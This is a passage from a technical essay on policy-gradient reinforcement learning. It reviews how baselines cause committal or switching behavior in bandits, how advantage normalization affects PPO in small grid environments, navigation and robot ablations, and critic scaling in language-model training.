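In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in bandits, one-step games in which the player chooses among several levers. Most of their analysis uses *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the update for the sampled action by that action's probability when the policy is a lookup table.

Suppose one lever pays 1 and the other pays 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the better lever, $\theta$ its logit minus the other lever's, $\alpha$ the step size and $b$ the baseline. One pull then changes $\theta$ by

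$$\Delta\theta = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(1-b)/p & \text{after the better lever} \\ \alpha\,b/(1-p) & \text{after the worse lever} \end{cases}$$

The average change is $\alpha(1-b) + \alpha b = \alpha$, whatever the baseline. Individual changes differ a great deal. At $p = 0.5$, in multiples of $\alpha$, they are:

| Baseline | After the better lever | After the worse lever | Average | Standard deviation |
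|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

Baselines of −1 and 2 give updates with the same average and the same noise, but the player learns differently. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so each update raises the probability of the lever the player pulled. A few bad pulls at the start therefore make further bad pulls more likely, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behavior. With a baseline of 2, both rewards are below the baseline, so each update lowers the probability of the lever the player pulled, and the player keeps switching.

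In the committal case, the player can get stuck on the worse lever permanently. With a baseline of −1, a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the first pull of the worse lever raises its probability from 50% to 73%, the second to 84% and the third to 91%. Multiplying all the probabilities in this sequence, including the initial 50%, gives a chance of about 24% that the player never pulls the better lever. Chung and colleagues ran this game 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs converged to the worse lever, from the smallest step size to the largest.

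They also proved that whether the baseline is too high or too low matters separately from the noise. The baseline with the least noise in this game is $1-p$. If the baseline is more than 1 point below that, the policy has a positive chance of converging to the worse lever. If it is within 1 point on either side, the policy converges to the better lever. If it is 1 point or more above, they proved only that the better lever's logit lead eventually passes any given threshold, not that it stays there.

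Even with the minimum-variance baseline, a policy can settle on a worse lever. Chung and colleagues used a three-lever game with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where starting logits of 0, 3 and 5 gave the levers probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, and with the value of the current policy. In 15 runs per baseline, some runs with the low baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline converged to the 0.7 lever. Every run with the high baseline reached the best lever, as did every run with the value baseline, although more slowly. A repeat with 40 runs gave the same pattern. When the policy started with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance and value baselines both did very well, but some runs with the low baseline still failed.

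The minimum-variance baseline fails because it can fall below 0.7, the second-best lever's reward, and pulling that lever then raises its probability. With a baseline of 0.85, the weights would be +0.15 for the best lever, −0.15 for the second and −0.85 for the third, so every pull would raise the best lever's probability. Chung and colleagues prove that for this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy, while with a noisier baseline the policy converges to the best lever with probability 1.

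They found similar behavior in a 10×10 grid of four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. Over 50 runs, policies trained with lower baselines became deterministic sooner and often got stuck. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent settled on a policy that never reached a goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave larger returns, although the policies stayed somewhat random and never became fully optimal.

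PPO uses ordinary gradients rather than natural ones, and the evidence for ordinary gradients is weaker. In the four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by a fixed amount made little difference with ordinary gradients. When Chung and colleagues matched the shift to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline again kept the policy more random, but it lowered the returns. They also proved that ordinary gradients converge to the better lever in the two-lever game with any baseline, though in practice a run with a negative baseline could stay near the worse lever for a long time.

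### Why the value baseline helps

The value baseline doesn't always reduce noise, though textbooks usually justify it that way. *ABC* (2026) gives a counterexample with ordinary gradients and the same rewards of 1 and 0. The variance of the gradient estimate is $p(1-p)^3$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the exact value as the baseline. The baseline increases the variance once $p$ exceeds $2/3$, and by a factor of 64 at $p = 0.9$.

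This result depends on where the rewards' zero point is. At $p = 0.9$, the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient estimate is 0.1, which is much closer to 0 (no baseline) than to the policy's value, 0.9. If the levers paid 11 and 10, the least noisy baseline would be 10.1 and the value would be 10.9, and using no baseline would give about 160 times the variance of using the value. Subtracting the critic's prediction therefore keeps a high level of return from adding noise, but it isn't generally the least noisy choice.

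Chung and colleagues show that as the better actions become more probable, the value baseline typically rises above the minimum-variance baseline. In the two-lever game, this happens once $p$ exceeds one half. The higher baseline makes updates less committal, which may explain part of the value baseline's success.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Earlier work had shown that natural policy gradient without a baseline, with positive rewards, has a positive chance of converging to the wrong action. They proved that it converges to the best action with probability 1 if the learner subtracts the value of the current policy. The expected shortfall after $t$ updates satisfies

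$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(a^*) - V_t\big] \;\le\; \frac{16\,R_{\max}^2}{\Delta\;\mathbb{E}[c^2]}\cdot\frac{K-1}{t}$$

Here $V_t$ is the policy's expected reward, $r(a^*)$ is the best action's mean reward, $K$ is the number of actions, $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best actions' mean rewards, and $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of any sampled reward. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. The paper proves that $c$ is above 0, but it can be tiny.

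The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The policy is a softmax over a table with one logit per action, and the learner samples one action per update from the current policy.
- The mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and sampled rewards are bounded.
- The baseline is the policy's true expected reward rather than a critic's estimate.
- The step size depends on the sampled action's probability and on how far its true mean reward is from the baseline, so it shrinks as training goes on.

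A second theorem extends the result to games with many states. It allows a constant step size but requires exact action-values, exact state values, and a starting distribution that gives every state nonzero probability.

The difference comes from how quickly the probability of the other actions falls. Noise can't explain it, because the variance of the natural gradient estimate grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline. Suppose the player pulls a lever worth 0.7 again and again. Without a baseline, the lever's logit grows by at least a fixed amount each time, and the probability of pulling any other lever falls exponentially. With the value baseline, the weight is 0.7 minus the policy's expected reward, which approaches 0 as the lever comes to dominate. The logit then grows only like the logarithm of the number of pulls $t$, and the probability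 of pulling any other lever falls no faster than about $1/t$.

Whether the player stops favoring the 0.7 lever depends on how fast the chance of trying another lever falls. If it falls like $1/t^2$, the expected number of further tries is finite, and the player may never try another lever again. If it falls like $1/t$, the expected number is infinite, and the player is certain to try another lever eventually. Once a better lever is likely enough to lift the policy's expected reward above 0.7, each pull of the 0.7 lever lowers that lever's probability.

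A policy that eventually learns to choose the best action can still take very long to do so. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97, with noise of 3 points up or down, and the second-best had an average reward of 0.95. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action. It stayed near a reward of 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best action.

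Later work shows that these theorems need a baseline because they use the natural gradient. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, call the 2022 paper's baseline "unrealistic" and prove that the ordinary softmax gradient converges to the best action without any baseline, at a rate of $1/t$ with a small constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee to any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same mean reward. The ordinary update scales the change to the sampled action's logit by one minus the action's probability, so the changes shrink as the policy commits to that action.

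No result here covers PPO directly, because PPO makes repeated passes over each batch and uses clipping and Adam. *Small steps no more* notes that methods that normalize the gradient can fail in the same way as the natural gradient, so an optimizer that enlarges small gradients could bring back some of the risk. But experiments in *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of tasks where reward drops abruptly to zero past a threshold, suggest that adaptive steps make the baseline less important. A baseline greatly reduced the drops in reward with plain gradient steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but made much less difference with adaptive steps.

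Clipping can reverse the baseline effect that Chung and colleagues found. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) presents a method for training language models on answers sampled from a different policy, which clips the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It finds that a positive baseline then makes the policy more deterministic, while a negative one discourages large departures from the sampling policy. The reversal comes entirely from the clipping, and PPO uses a different clipping rule, so neither direction of the effect automatically applies to PPO.

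Advantage normalization subtracts the batch mean, which acts as a further baseline. If the critic's predictions are too low and every raw advantage is positive, the raw update reinforces every action the policy tried. After the subtraction the weights sum to 0, so the update can't reinforce them all. But the subtraction also gives a negative weight to any action whose positive advantage is below the batch mean, and Qi and colleagues object that this hampers exploration. For example, if an action has an advantage of +0.1 in a batch that averages +0.3, the update pushes its probability down even though it did better than the critic expected.

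### Common actions have small advantages

Early commitment can also affect which parts of the state a policy uses. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own behavior creates misleading correlations in its training data. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that usually fetches coffee through a corridor and visits the printer room only when it has to make copies. Because of this correlation, when someone blocks the corridor and the robot goes for coffee through the printer room, it comes back with copies.

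His main test environment, Key2Door, is a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at the left end and a door at the right end. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key, and moves left or right at each step. Reaching the door gives 1 point with the key and 0 without it, and every step subtracts 0.01. In training the agent always starts at location 2, so an agent that follows the best route always has the key from location 3 onward. There it can ignore whether it has the key and go right based on its location alone. In the evaluation version the agent starts at location 6 without the key, so an agent with that habit goes right to the door and gets 0 points for reaching it.

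Suau argues that training on advantages works against such habits. Suppose the network uses only part of the state, $\Phi(s)$, which in Key2Door might be the location alone. The critic then predicts one value for all the states that share a location, which is the average over all state-action pairs there, weighted by how often the policy produces them. If a pair $(s,a)$ makes up a fraction $P$ of these cases and the remaining pairs have an average action-value of $\tilde{Q}$, the advantage is

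$$A_\Phi(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \big[P\,Q(s,a) + (1-P)\,\tilde{Q}\big] = (1-P)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

For a given difference between a pair and its alternatives, the pair's advantage shrinks as the pair becomes more common, because $1-P$ shrinks. The theorem assumes that the action-value comes from observed returns and so reflects the full state. If the learner estimated $Q$ entirely with a network that did not use the key, the result would not hold in this form.

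Suau calculated action-values and advantages at location 6 for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities. Each cell below gives the action-value and then the advantage for a critic that uses only the location.

| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key | Right, with key | Left, with key | Right, no key | Left, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 / +0.305 | 0.662 / −0.033 | 0 / −0.695 | 0.038 / −0.657 |
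| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 / +0.040 | 0.905 / −0.055 | 0 / −0.960 | 0.504 / −0.456 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 / +0.006 | 0.950 / −0.044 | 0 / −0.994 | 0.759 / −0.235 |

Going right with the key keeps an action-value of 1, while its advantage falls from 0.305 to 0.006 as the action becomes routine. Going right without the key has an action-value of 0, so an update weighted by action-values never directly lowers the probability of this mistake. Its advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994 as the mistake becomes rarer. Without the key, both actions have negative advantages because the critic predicts return as if the agent had it, but the advantage of going right is much more negative.

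The exact gradient is the same whether actions are weighted by action-values or by advantages, so the benefit of advantages depends on finite batches. Suppose the policy chooses the best action 90% of the time and a batch contains ten visits to location 6, all with the key. There is a 35% chance that the agent goes right on all ten. Weighting by action-values then adds a total weight of 10 toward going right, while weighting by advantages adds 0.06. Because the network shares parameters between states, much of the push toward going right also affects what the agent does without the key. Weighting by action-values thus produces the committal behavior that Chung and colleagues described, and here it makes the policy rely on location alone.

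### PPO on action-values and on advantages

Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE in Key2Door and two other small grid environments, weighting the updates by action-values in some runs and advantages in others. He used Stable-Baselines3, networks with two layers of 128 units and an entropy weight of 0.01, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

In Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color. It receives its last 30 observations as input, so it can look back at the signal. Once it follows a separate path for each color, its location also reveals the signal. The evaluation version adds ice that makes the agent slip between the paths. In Diversion, the best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the part of its observation that gives the row. It can no longer do so in the evaluation version, which forces it into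 the bottom row.

With both algorithms, agents trained on advantages did well in the training and evaluation versions of all three environments, while those trained on action-values did poorly in the evaluation versions. Larger batches helped the action-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion, as we would expect if the problem comes from unrepresentative samples, but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

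Suau also measured how much the policies' action probabilities depended on the information they needed, by computing the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the key at each location, at three points in training. The advantage-trained policy depended more on the key than the policy trained on action-values did. In Frozen T-Maze, after 100,000 steps, the action-value policy ignored the signal almost everywhere except at the start, while the advantage policy used it throughout the maze. Several routes are equally short, but the action-value policy had settled on one for each color, while the advantage policy kept using a variety of routes.

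### What normalization changed in Key2Door

*Bad Habits* reported that PPO generalizes poorly away from its usual paths, even though PPO trains on advantages by default. Suau suspected that advantage normalization was the cause, and compared PPO with and without it in the evaluation versions. In Key2Door, the normalized agents performed poorly, while those trained on raw advantages succeeded. He argues that rescaling removes the differences in advantage size that make the policy attend to the key.

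This can't be true within a single batch, where rescaling keeps the ratios between advantages. The differences that disappear are those between batches. Take the policy that chooses the best action 90% of the time, and compare two hypothetical batches of ten actions at location 6:

| Batch | Raw advantages | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Nine right with the key, one left with the key | +0.006 and −0.044 | +0.33 and −3 |
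| Nine right with the key, one right without the key | +0.006 and −0.994 | +0.33 and −3 |

Before normalization, the mistake without the key has 23 times the weight of an unnecessary step to the left with the key. After normalization, their weights are equal. Normalization also multiplies the weight of the routine action, going right with the key, by 55 in both batches. It therefore restores much of the reinforcement of common actions that advantages remove according to the theorem. Real minibatches of 32 steps mix several locations and include the critic's errors, so the weights wouldn't match exactly, but the calculation shows how Suau's mechanism can work.

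His experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, because either the subtraction or the division could have caused the failure. Normalization also enlarges the updates of a nearly deterministic policy, which could speed up commitment for reasons unrelated to the key. Training one group with only the subtraction and another with only the division would help separate these explanations. The KL measurements compare action-value training with advantage training, so the evidence that normalized agents ignore the key is their failure in the evaluation environment.

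The environments are also tiny, and Suau and his coauthors designed them to produce policy confounding. They draw no conclusion about larger problems and say that training on advantages doesn't guarantee that a policy will use the right features. Their results make it plausible that normalization can change which parts of the state a policy responds to, but they don't show how often this happens in robot control or language-model training.

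### Knowing about the key and knowing the return

The key partly determines the return. At location 6, the policy that chooses the best action 90% of the time has an expected return of about 0.995 points with the key and 0.68 without it. A policy whose actions depend on the key must carry information about it, and a researcher could combine that information with the location to predict the return. As with the rooms in the two-room game, an accurate prediction wouldn't show that the network itself estimates the return.

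If a normalized agent ignores the key when choosing actions, its action probabilities at location 6 are the same with and without the key, so they don't show whether the expected return is 0.995 or 0.68. Its hidden activations might still record the key, because the key is one of the network's inputs and the network may carry it forward without using it. Suau measured only action probabilities, so his results don't settle whether the activations record the key.

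The Key2Door runs also contain no evidence about the unit of return, because they all used a reward of 1 for the door and a penalty of 0.01 per step. If Suau had multiplied both by ten, the normalized agents would have received the same weights once the critic had adjusted, and they could have ignored the key in the same way. Information about the key is lost because of how normalization weights rare and common events, and this would happen even if the policy could learn how large a point is in some other way.

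## Deciding whether to normalize: evidence from PPO ablations

Suau's environments are tiny. Developers deciding whether to normalize advantages usually look at larger ablations, which compare results with one part of an algorithm switched on or off. These experiments measure score, stability or the amount of tuning an algorithm needs, but not what the trained policy encodes about return. They are still relevant to that question because they inform the developer's choice, which determines whether the unit of reward stays in the actor's training signal.

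### The options

The last column of the table supposes that a designer multiplies every reward by ten and that the critic has caught up.

| Option | Subtracts | Divides by | Effect on the actor's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | ten times larger |
| Per minibatch | minibatch mean | minibatch standard deviation | none |
| Per batch | mean of all the collected data | standard deviation of the same data | none |
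| Scale only | nothing | standard deviation of the advantages | none |
| Percentile scaling | nothing | moving gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns | none, once the moving gap has adjusted |
| Percentile scaling with a floor | nothing | the same gap, or 1 if the gap is smaller | ten times larger while the gap stays below 1 point, none if it was already above 1 |

The usual argument for dividing advantages by their standard deviation is that rewards differ in size from task to task, so a learning rate or entropy weight that suits one task can fail on another. Normalizing per minibatch is the common default, but the mean and standard deviation of a small minibatch are noisy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. Dividing without subtracting the mean preserves the sign of each advantage, so an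 action that beat the critic's prediction always gets a positive push.

Percentile scaling, which Hafner and colleagues used in DreamerV3, measures the spread of the returns instead of the advantages. The difference matters late in training. Suppose the player in the two-room game visits both rooms equally often and always pulls the red lever. The returns are 10 and 2, so the divisor is 8, and a critic error of 0.01 points becomes a weight of about 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation of the advantages would enlarge the same errors to about 1. But if only 3% of the returns are above 0 and the rest are 0, both percentiles are 0, and the scaling needs its floor on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

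The argument for leaving advantages alone is that they shrink as the policy improves, and the updates shrink with them.

### Early tests on simulated robots

The early evidence was stronger for scaling rewards than for normalizing advantages. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared standard PPO code with a stripped-down version that had no reward scaling, default network initialization and a fixed learning rate. They concluded that PPO needs many such code-level choices to reach the performance claimed for it.

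Hsu and colleagues then tested reward scaling by itself on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. It more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. Dividing the rewards by a constant worked as well as dividing by a running standard deviation, so the gain didn't depend on the divisor adapting during training. They suspected that scaling brings the rewards closer in size to an untrained critic's first predictions. Without it, the early advantages consist mostly of raw reward. In the first 100 training steps, scaling changed the distribution of normalized advantages most on the three robots where it improved performance most.

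In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz and colleagues compared over 50 design choices by training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They wrote that normalizing advantages per minibatch "seems not to affect the performance too much". Normalizing the critic's targets mattered far more. It was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. They weren't sure why, but suspected that normalizing the targets changes how fast the critic learns.

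Hsu and colleagues also compared PPO with and without advantage normalization on MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per task and a million steps per run. Normalization improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others, and they left the question of when it helps or hurts to future work.

### Normalization as a changing step size

Hsu and colleagues did offer a way to understand the mixed result. In the version of PPO with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ instead of clipping, normalized advantages turn the exact update into

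$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \mu}{\beta\sigma}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

The mean $\mu$ drops out because it contributes the same factor to every action in a state. Normalizing therefore has the same effect as changing the step size from $1/\beta$ to $1/(\beta\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of advantages in the current batch.

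Suppose $\beta = 3$, the value Hsu and colleagues used, and an action is 1 point better than average. With raw advantages, each update multiplies the action's probability by 1.40 before renormalizing, at any stage of training. With normalized advantages, the factor is 1.07 when $\sigma$ is 5 and 1.95 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Normalization therefore made the steps grow, relative to those with raw advantages, on tasks where $\sigma$ dropped early in training, and shrink on tasks where $\sigma$ rose. Each task got a step-size schedule that nobody had chosen, and some of these schedules probably suited their tasks better than others.

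Hsu and colleagues also proved a convergence bound that allows the step size to change between updates. For a one-state game with exact advantages and the normalized step size $\eta/\sigma_k$ at update $k$, where $\eta = 1/\beta$, it simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r(a^*) - V_k}{\sigma_k} \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}{\eta K} + \frac{\alpha}{\eta} + \eta$$

The left side is the average shortfall from the best action's reward, measured in standard deviations of the advantages instead of points. On the right, the first term reflects how far the starting policy $\pi_0$ is from the best policy $\pi^*$, and $\alpha$ is the error from solving each update only approximately.

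The bound requires $\eta$ times the largest normalized advantage to stay below 1. In a two-action game without noise, the largest normalized advantage is about 10 when the better action has a probability of 99%, and about 100 at 99.99%. Any fixed $\eta$ therefore violates the condition once the policy is certain enough. Raw advantages never exceed the reward gap, so a small enough fixed $\eta$ satisfies the condition throughout training. Training can still succeed outside the bound, but normalization needs more care as the policy becomes more certain. This analysis applies only loosely to clipped PPO with Adam, because Adam already cancels slow changes in gradient size.

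### A navigation task where normalization did harm

The clearest early evidence against normalization came from a different kind of task. In *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated indoor scenes. The agent received its position relative to the goal and input from a color camera, a depth sensor or both. It could move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal. The table reports SPL, a score that rises with the success rate and falls with detours, as a percentage.

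Wijmans and colleagues varied the sensors, the dataset of scenes (Gibson or Matterport3D), the image-processing network (a small three-layer network or the deeper ResNet18), and the PPO settings. Settings 1 had a clipping range of 0.1 and minibatches of 128 steps, and settings 2 had a range of 0.2 and minibatches of 384. They ran each condition five times, trained each agent for 75 million frames, and tested the agents in scenes held out from training. The table shows part of the results.

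| Network, sensor, settings | Gibson, normalized | Gibson, raw | Matterport3D, normalized | Matterport3D, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, depth, 1 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| Small, color, 1 | 53.9 | 57.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Small, color, 2 | 11.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| ResNet18, color, 1 | 60.1 | 65.4 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| ResNet18, color, 2 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| ResNet18, depth, 2 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 66.9 |

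With the small network, normalized agents had the lower average in all 12 comparisons. The 95% interval for the 11.2 in the third row extends about 20 points either way, which would fit one run that learned the task and four that stayed at zero. With ResNet18, normalized agents had the higher average in five of 12 comparisons. Wijmans and colleagues describe the ResNet18 differences as statistically insignificant, although the intervals for the color camera in Gibson with settings 1 (60.1 against 65.4) don't overlap. With both networks, the normalized agents' performance sometimes collapsed during training and soon recovered.

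They tested two possible causes. Early in training, the advantages can be very small, so dividing by their standard deviation could produce sudden large gradients. Later, a minibatch could give a poor estimate of the mean and standard deviation. They set a minimum of 1 on the standard deviation and replaced the minibatch statistics with moving averages. The collapses still occurred, although in Gibson, with the color camera and settings 2, the small network's SPL rose from 11.2 to 61.8, close to the 63.2 it reached with raw advantages.

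Wijmans and colleagues concluded that a small standard deviation probably explains the early harm. But they changed the floor and the averaging together, so the test doesn't separate the two causes. The floor also makes the weights depend on the unit of reward again, because the code divides by 1 while the standard deviation of the advantages is below 1 point.

### Tuned scores and untuned scores

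An ablation that compares two versions of PPO at the same settings may favor the version those settings suit. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White) addresses this by testing 625 combinations of settings: five values each for the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy weight and the GAE parameter $\lambda$. They trained plain PPO and six variants on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of 3 million steps per combination, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

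They scored each run by its average return over all of training, rescaled to make tasks with different reward sizes comparable. A variant's *tuned score* is its average across tasks when each task gets its own best settings. Its *sensitivity* is the tuned score minus its average score with the best single group of settings for all tasks. Suppose settings X score 0.9 on one robot and 0.3 on another, while settings Y score 0.4 and 0.8. The tuned score is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. X and Y each average 0.6 across the two robots, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

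Every kind of advantage normalization raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity compared with raw advantages. Per-minibatch normalization raised the tuned score more than the sensitivity, so by the definition of sensitivity, its best settings shared across all five robots must also have beaten the best shared settings for raw advantages. Both percentile methods raised the sensitivity more than the tuned score, so they did worse than raw advantages when the robots had to share settings.

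These results count against the claim that normalization makes PPO easier to tune. However, they cover five fairly similar robots, and normalization should help most when reward sizes differ widely. The grid Adkins and colleagues used also stopped at $\lambda = 0.9$, below the usual 0.95. When they left out each robot in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to raw PPO.

Tuning may also explain a disagreement about another DreamerV3 technique, the *symlog* function. This function, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, compresses large numbers, turning 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan and colleagues reported that applying it to the critic's targets was one of the most useful tricks on Atari games without reward clipping, but they didn't tune the settings for each variant. Adkins and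 colleagues did, and found that the same change lowered PPO's score on the simulated robots. They noted that rewards on these tasks may not vary enough for symlog to help, so the difference in tasks could explain the disagreement equally well.

### Reward scaling and the fit of the critic

Reward scaling is not crucial in general, contrary to an early finding. Wang and colleagues trained the critic of a plain policy gradient algorithm, without PPO's clipping or repeated policy updates, for more gradient steps per batch. With 50 or more steps, this algorithm matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, with five runs per task. Reward scaling helped when the critic took 1 or 10 steps per batch, but made no significant difference at 100. It also made little difference to PPO, whose critic took 320 steps.

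This seems to contradict Hsu and colleagues, who saw rewards more than double on some of the same robots. Their critic took about as many steps per batch as the one in Wang and colleagues' PPO, but its learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ rather than $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so a critic with a rate 15 times lower needs far longer to learn to predict returns in the thousands. Dividing the rewards makes those returns smaller, so the critic can reach them sooner. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results. It also fits Andrychowicz and colleagues' suspicion that the scale of the critic's targets matters because it affects how quickly the critic fits them.

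Wang and colleagues turned advantage normalization off by default in both PPO and the simpler algorithm. Their experiments show that PPO can learn these tasks without it, but not whether it helps.

Language-model training has similar trouble with the critic. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, traced part of PPO's instability to prompts whose returns vary a lot. For a critic with a linear output layer, the expected squared size of that layer's gradient on a prompt $s$ is proportional to

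$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R \mid s)$$

Only the first term shrinks as the critic improves. If the critic is accurate on two prompts whose returns have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, the noisier prompt contributes 25 times as much squared gradient.

Their remedy divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns. In an ablation on coding problems with each batch split into four critic minibatches, training collapsed without this weighting and did not recover, but kept its gains with it. In a repeat test, the full method, which also uses a different rule for unfinished answers, avoided collapse in all three runs, while the strongest baseline collapsed in two of three. The weighting doesn't change which prediction minimizes the loss, so a developer can use it to stabilize the critic and still have the critic learn the expected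 return in points.

### Small leftover advantages near the optimum

Qi and colleagues make the main recent case against advantage normalization. They found that it kept enlarging a few extreme advantages when a language model trained on problems it could already solve. Their reasoning follows from the step-size account. Suppose each answer earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the critic predicts the success rate accurately. At a success rate of 50%, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalization doubles them. At 99.9%, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so normalization multiplies the advantages, and any remaining critic error in them, by 32.

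Qi and colleagues tested removing advantage normalization only after fixing other parts of PPO. The training reward collapsed with standard ratio clipping, so they limited how far each token's probability could move instead. They also kept the critic's predictions between the lowest and highest possible reward, and trained the critic on the final reward rather than on targets that included its own earlier predictions. Their result therefore applies to PPO with a fairly good critic. Each iteration used 1,024 answers in four minibatches, with one pass over the data, and training ran for 1,500 iterations.

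Qi and colleagues' comparison on their larger set of problems, where removing normalization brought only a modest gain, also used a critic with access to the reference answers. Their tests on models with 30 billion parameters don't isolate normalization, because the baseline both normalized advantages and left the critic's predictions unbounded, and either could explain why it did worse. They nevertheless recommend raw advantages as a general default. Their evidence best supports this for training runs that come close to the maximum reward.

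*Magistral* (2025), a report on a language model trained to reason, found no significant difference between normalizing advantages by minibatch, by prompt or not at all. The model was trained with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how close training gets to the best policy. Normalization matters most when the advantages have become small, and a run that stops early may never reach that stage. Qi and colleagues suggest that this explains the modest effect on their larger dataset. On some simulated robots, the standard deviation of the advantages rises during training, so normalization shrinks the steps instead of enlarging them.

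Small minibatches explain less of normalization's failures than we might expect. The navigation agents with the small network and the color camera learned something with minibatches of 128 steps but failed with 384, though the wider clipping range may have caused that. When Wijmans and colleagues varied the minibatch size with normalization turned off, the average SPL after 40 million frames rose from 7.3 with minibatches of 32 steps to 30.6 with 384. PPO therefore benefits from large minibatches for reasons unrelated to the advantage statistics, so a large-batch run that trains well isn't evidence that better statistics were responsible.

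A language model's answer may contain thousands of tokens, but they share one final reward, so the number of tokens in a minibatch can be misleading. At a success rate of 99.9%, about 77% of minibatches of 256 answers contain no wrong answer, and in those minibatches normalization enlarges only the critic's errors.

The studies also differ in whether the actor and critic share layers. In the navigation agents, they shared most of their layers, so normalizing the advantages changes the balance between the policy loss and the value loss in those layers. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that normalization gives the policy loss more weight early in training, which would speed up early learning but worsen the final result. Adkins and colleagues used separate networks with separate optimizers, so their agents had no such balance.

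The choice of score may matter as much. Adkins and colleagues averaged return over all of training, which gives credit for learning quickly, while Wijmans and colleagues scored the best version of each agent. Wijmans and colleagues also ran a second experiment with one day of computation per agent, which allowed about 8 million frames for ResNet18 with settings 1. With the color camera in Gibson, normalized agents scored 41.8 against 37.6 for unnormalized agents under this short budget, but 60.1 against 65.4 after 75 million frames. The same reversal appears in five of the other 23 combinations of sensor, settings, network and dataset, all five with settings 1, while two combinations with settings 2 show the opposite. The intervals for the short runs overlap in five of the six reversals, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it shows how normalization could improve the average over training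 and worsen the final policy.

### From scores to what the policy encodes

Comparing scores can't show whether a policy encodes the unit of reward. If normalized and raw agents do equally well on a robot task, doing well on that task doesn't require the unit, but the raw agent could still encode it. Similarly, two critics can lead to the same score while one predicts returns in the thousands and the other predicts those returns divided by 100, as in the runs where reward scaling made no difference.

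The ablations show that knowing a policy was trained with PPO isn't enough to conclude that the actor's weights were free of reward units. Wang and colleagues got good results with raw advantages and unscaled rewards, Wijmans and colleagues recommend against normalization, and Qi and colleagues want raw advantages to be the default. In all of these setups, the size of each update before Adam depends on the scale of the reward. This doesn't establish whether the final probabilities reflect that scale, because without an entropy bonus the actor's logit gaps have no fixed value to settle at.

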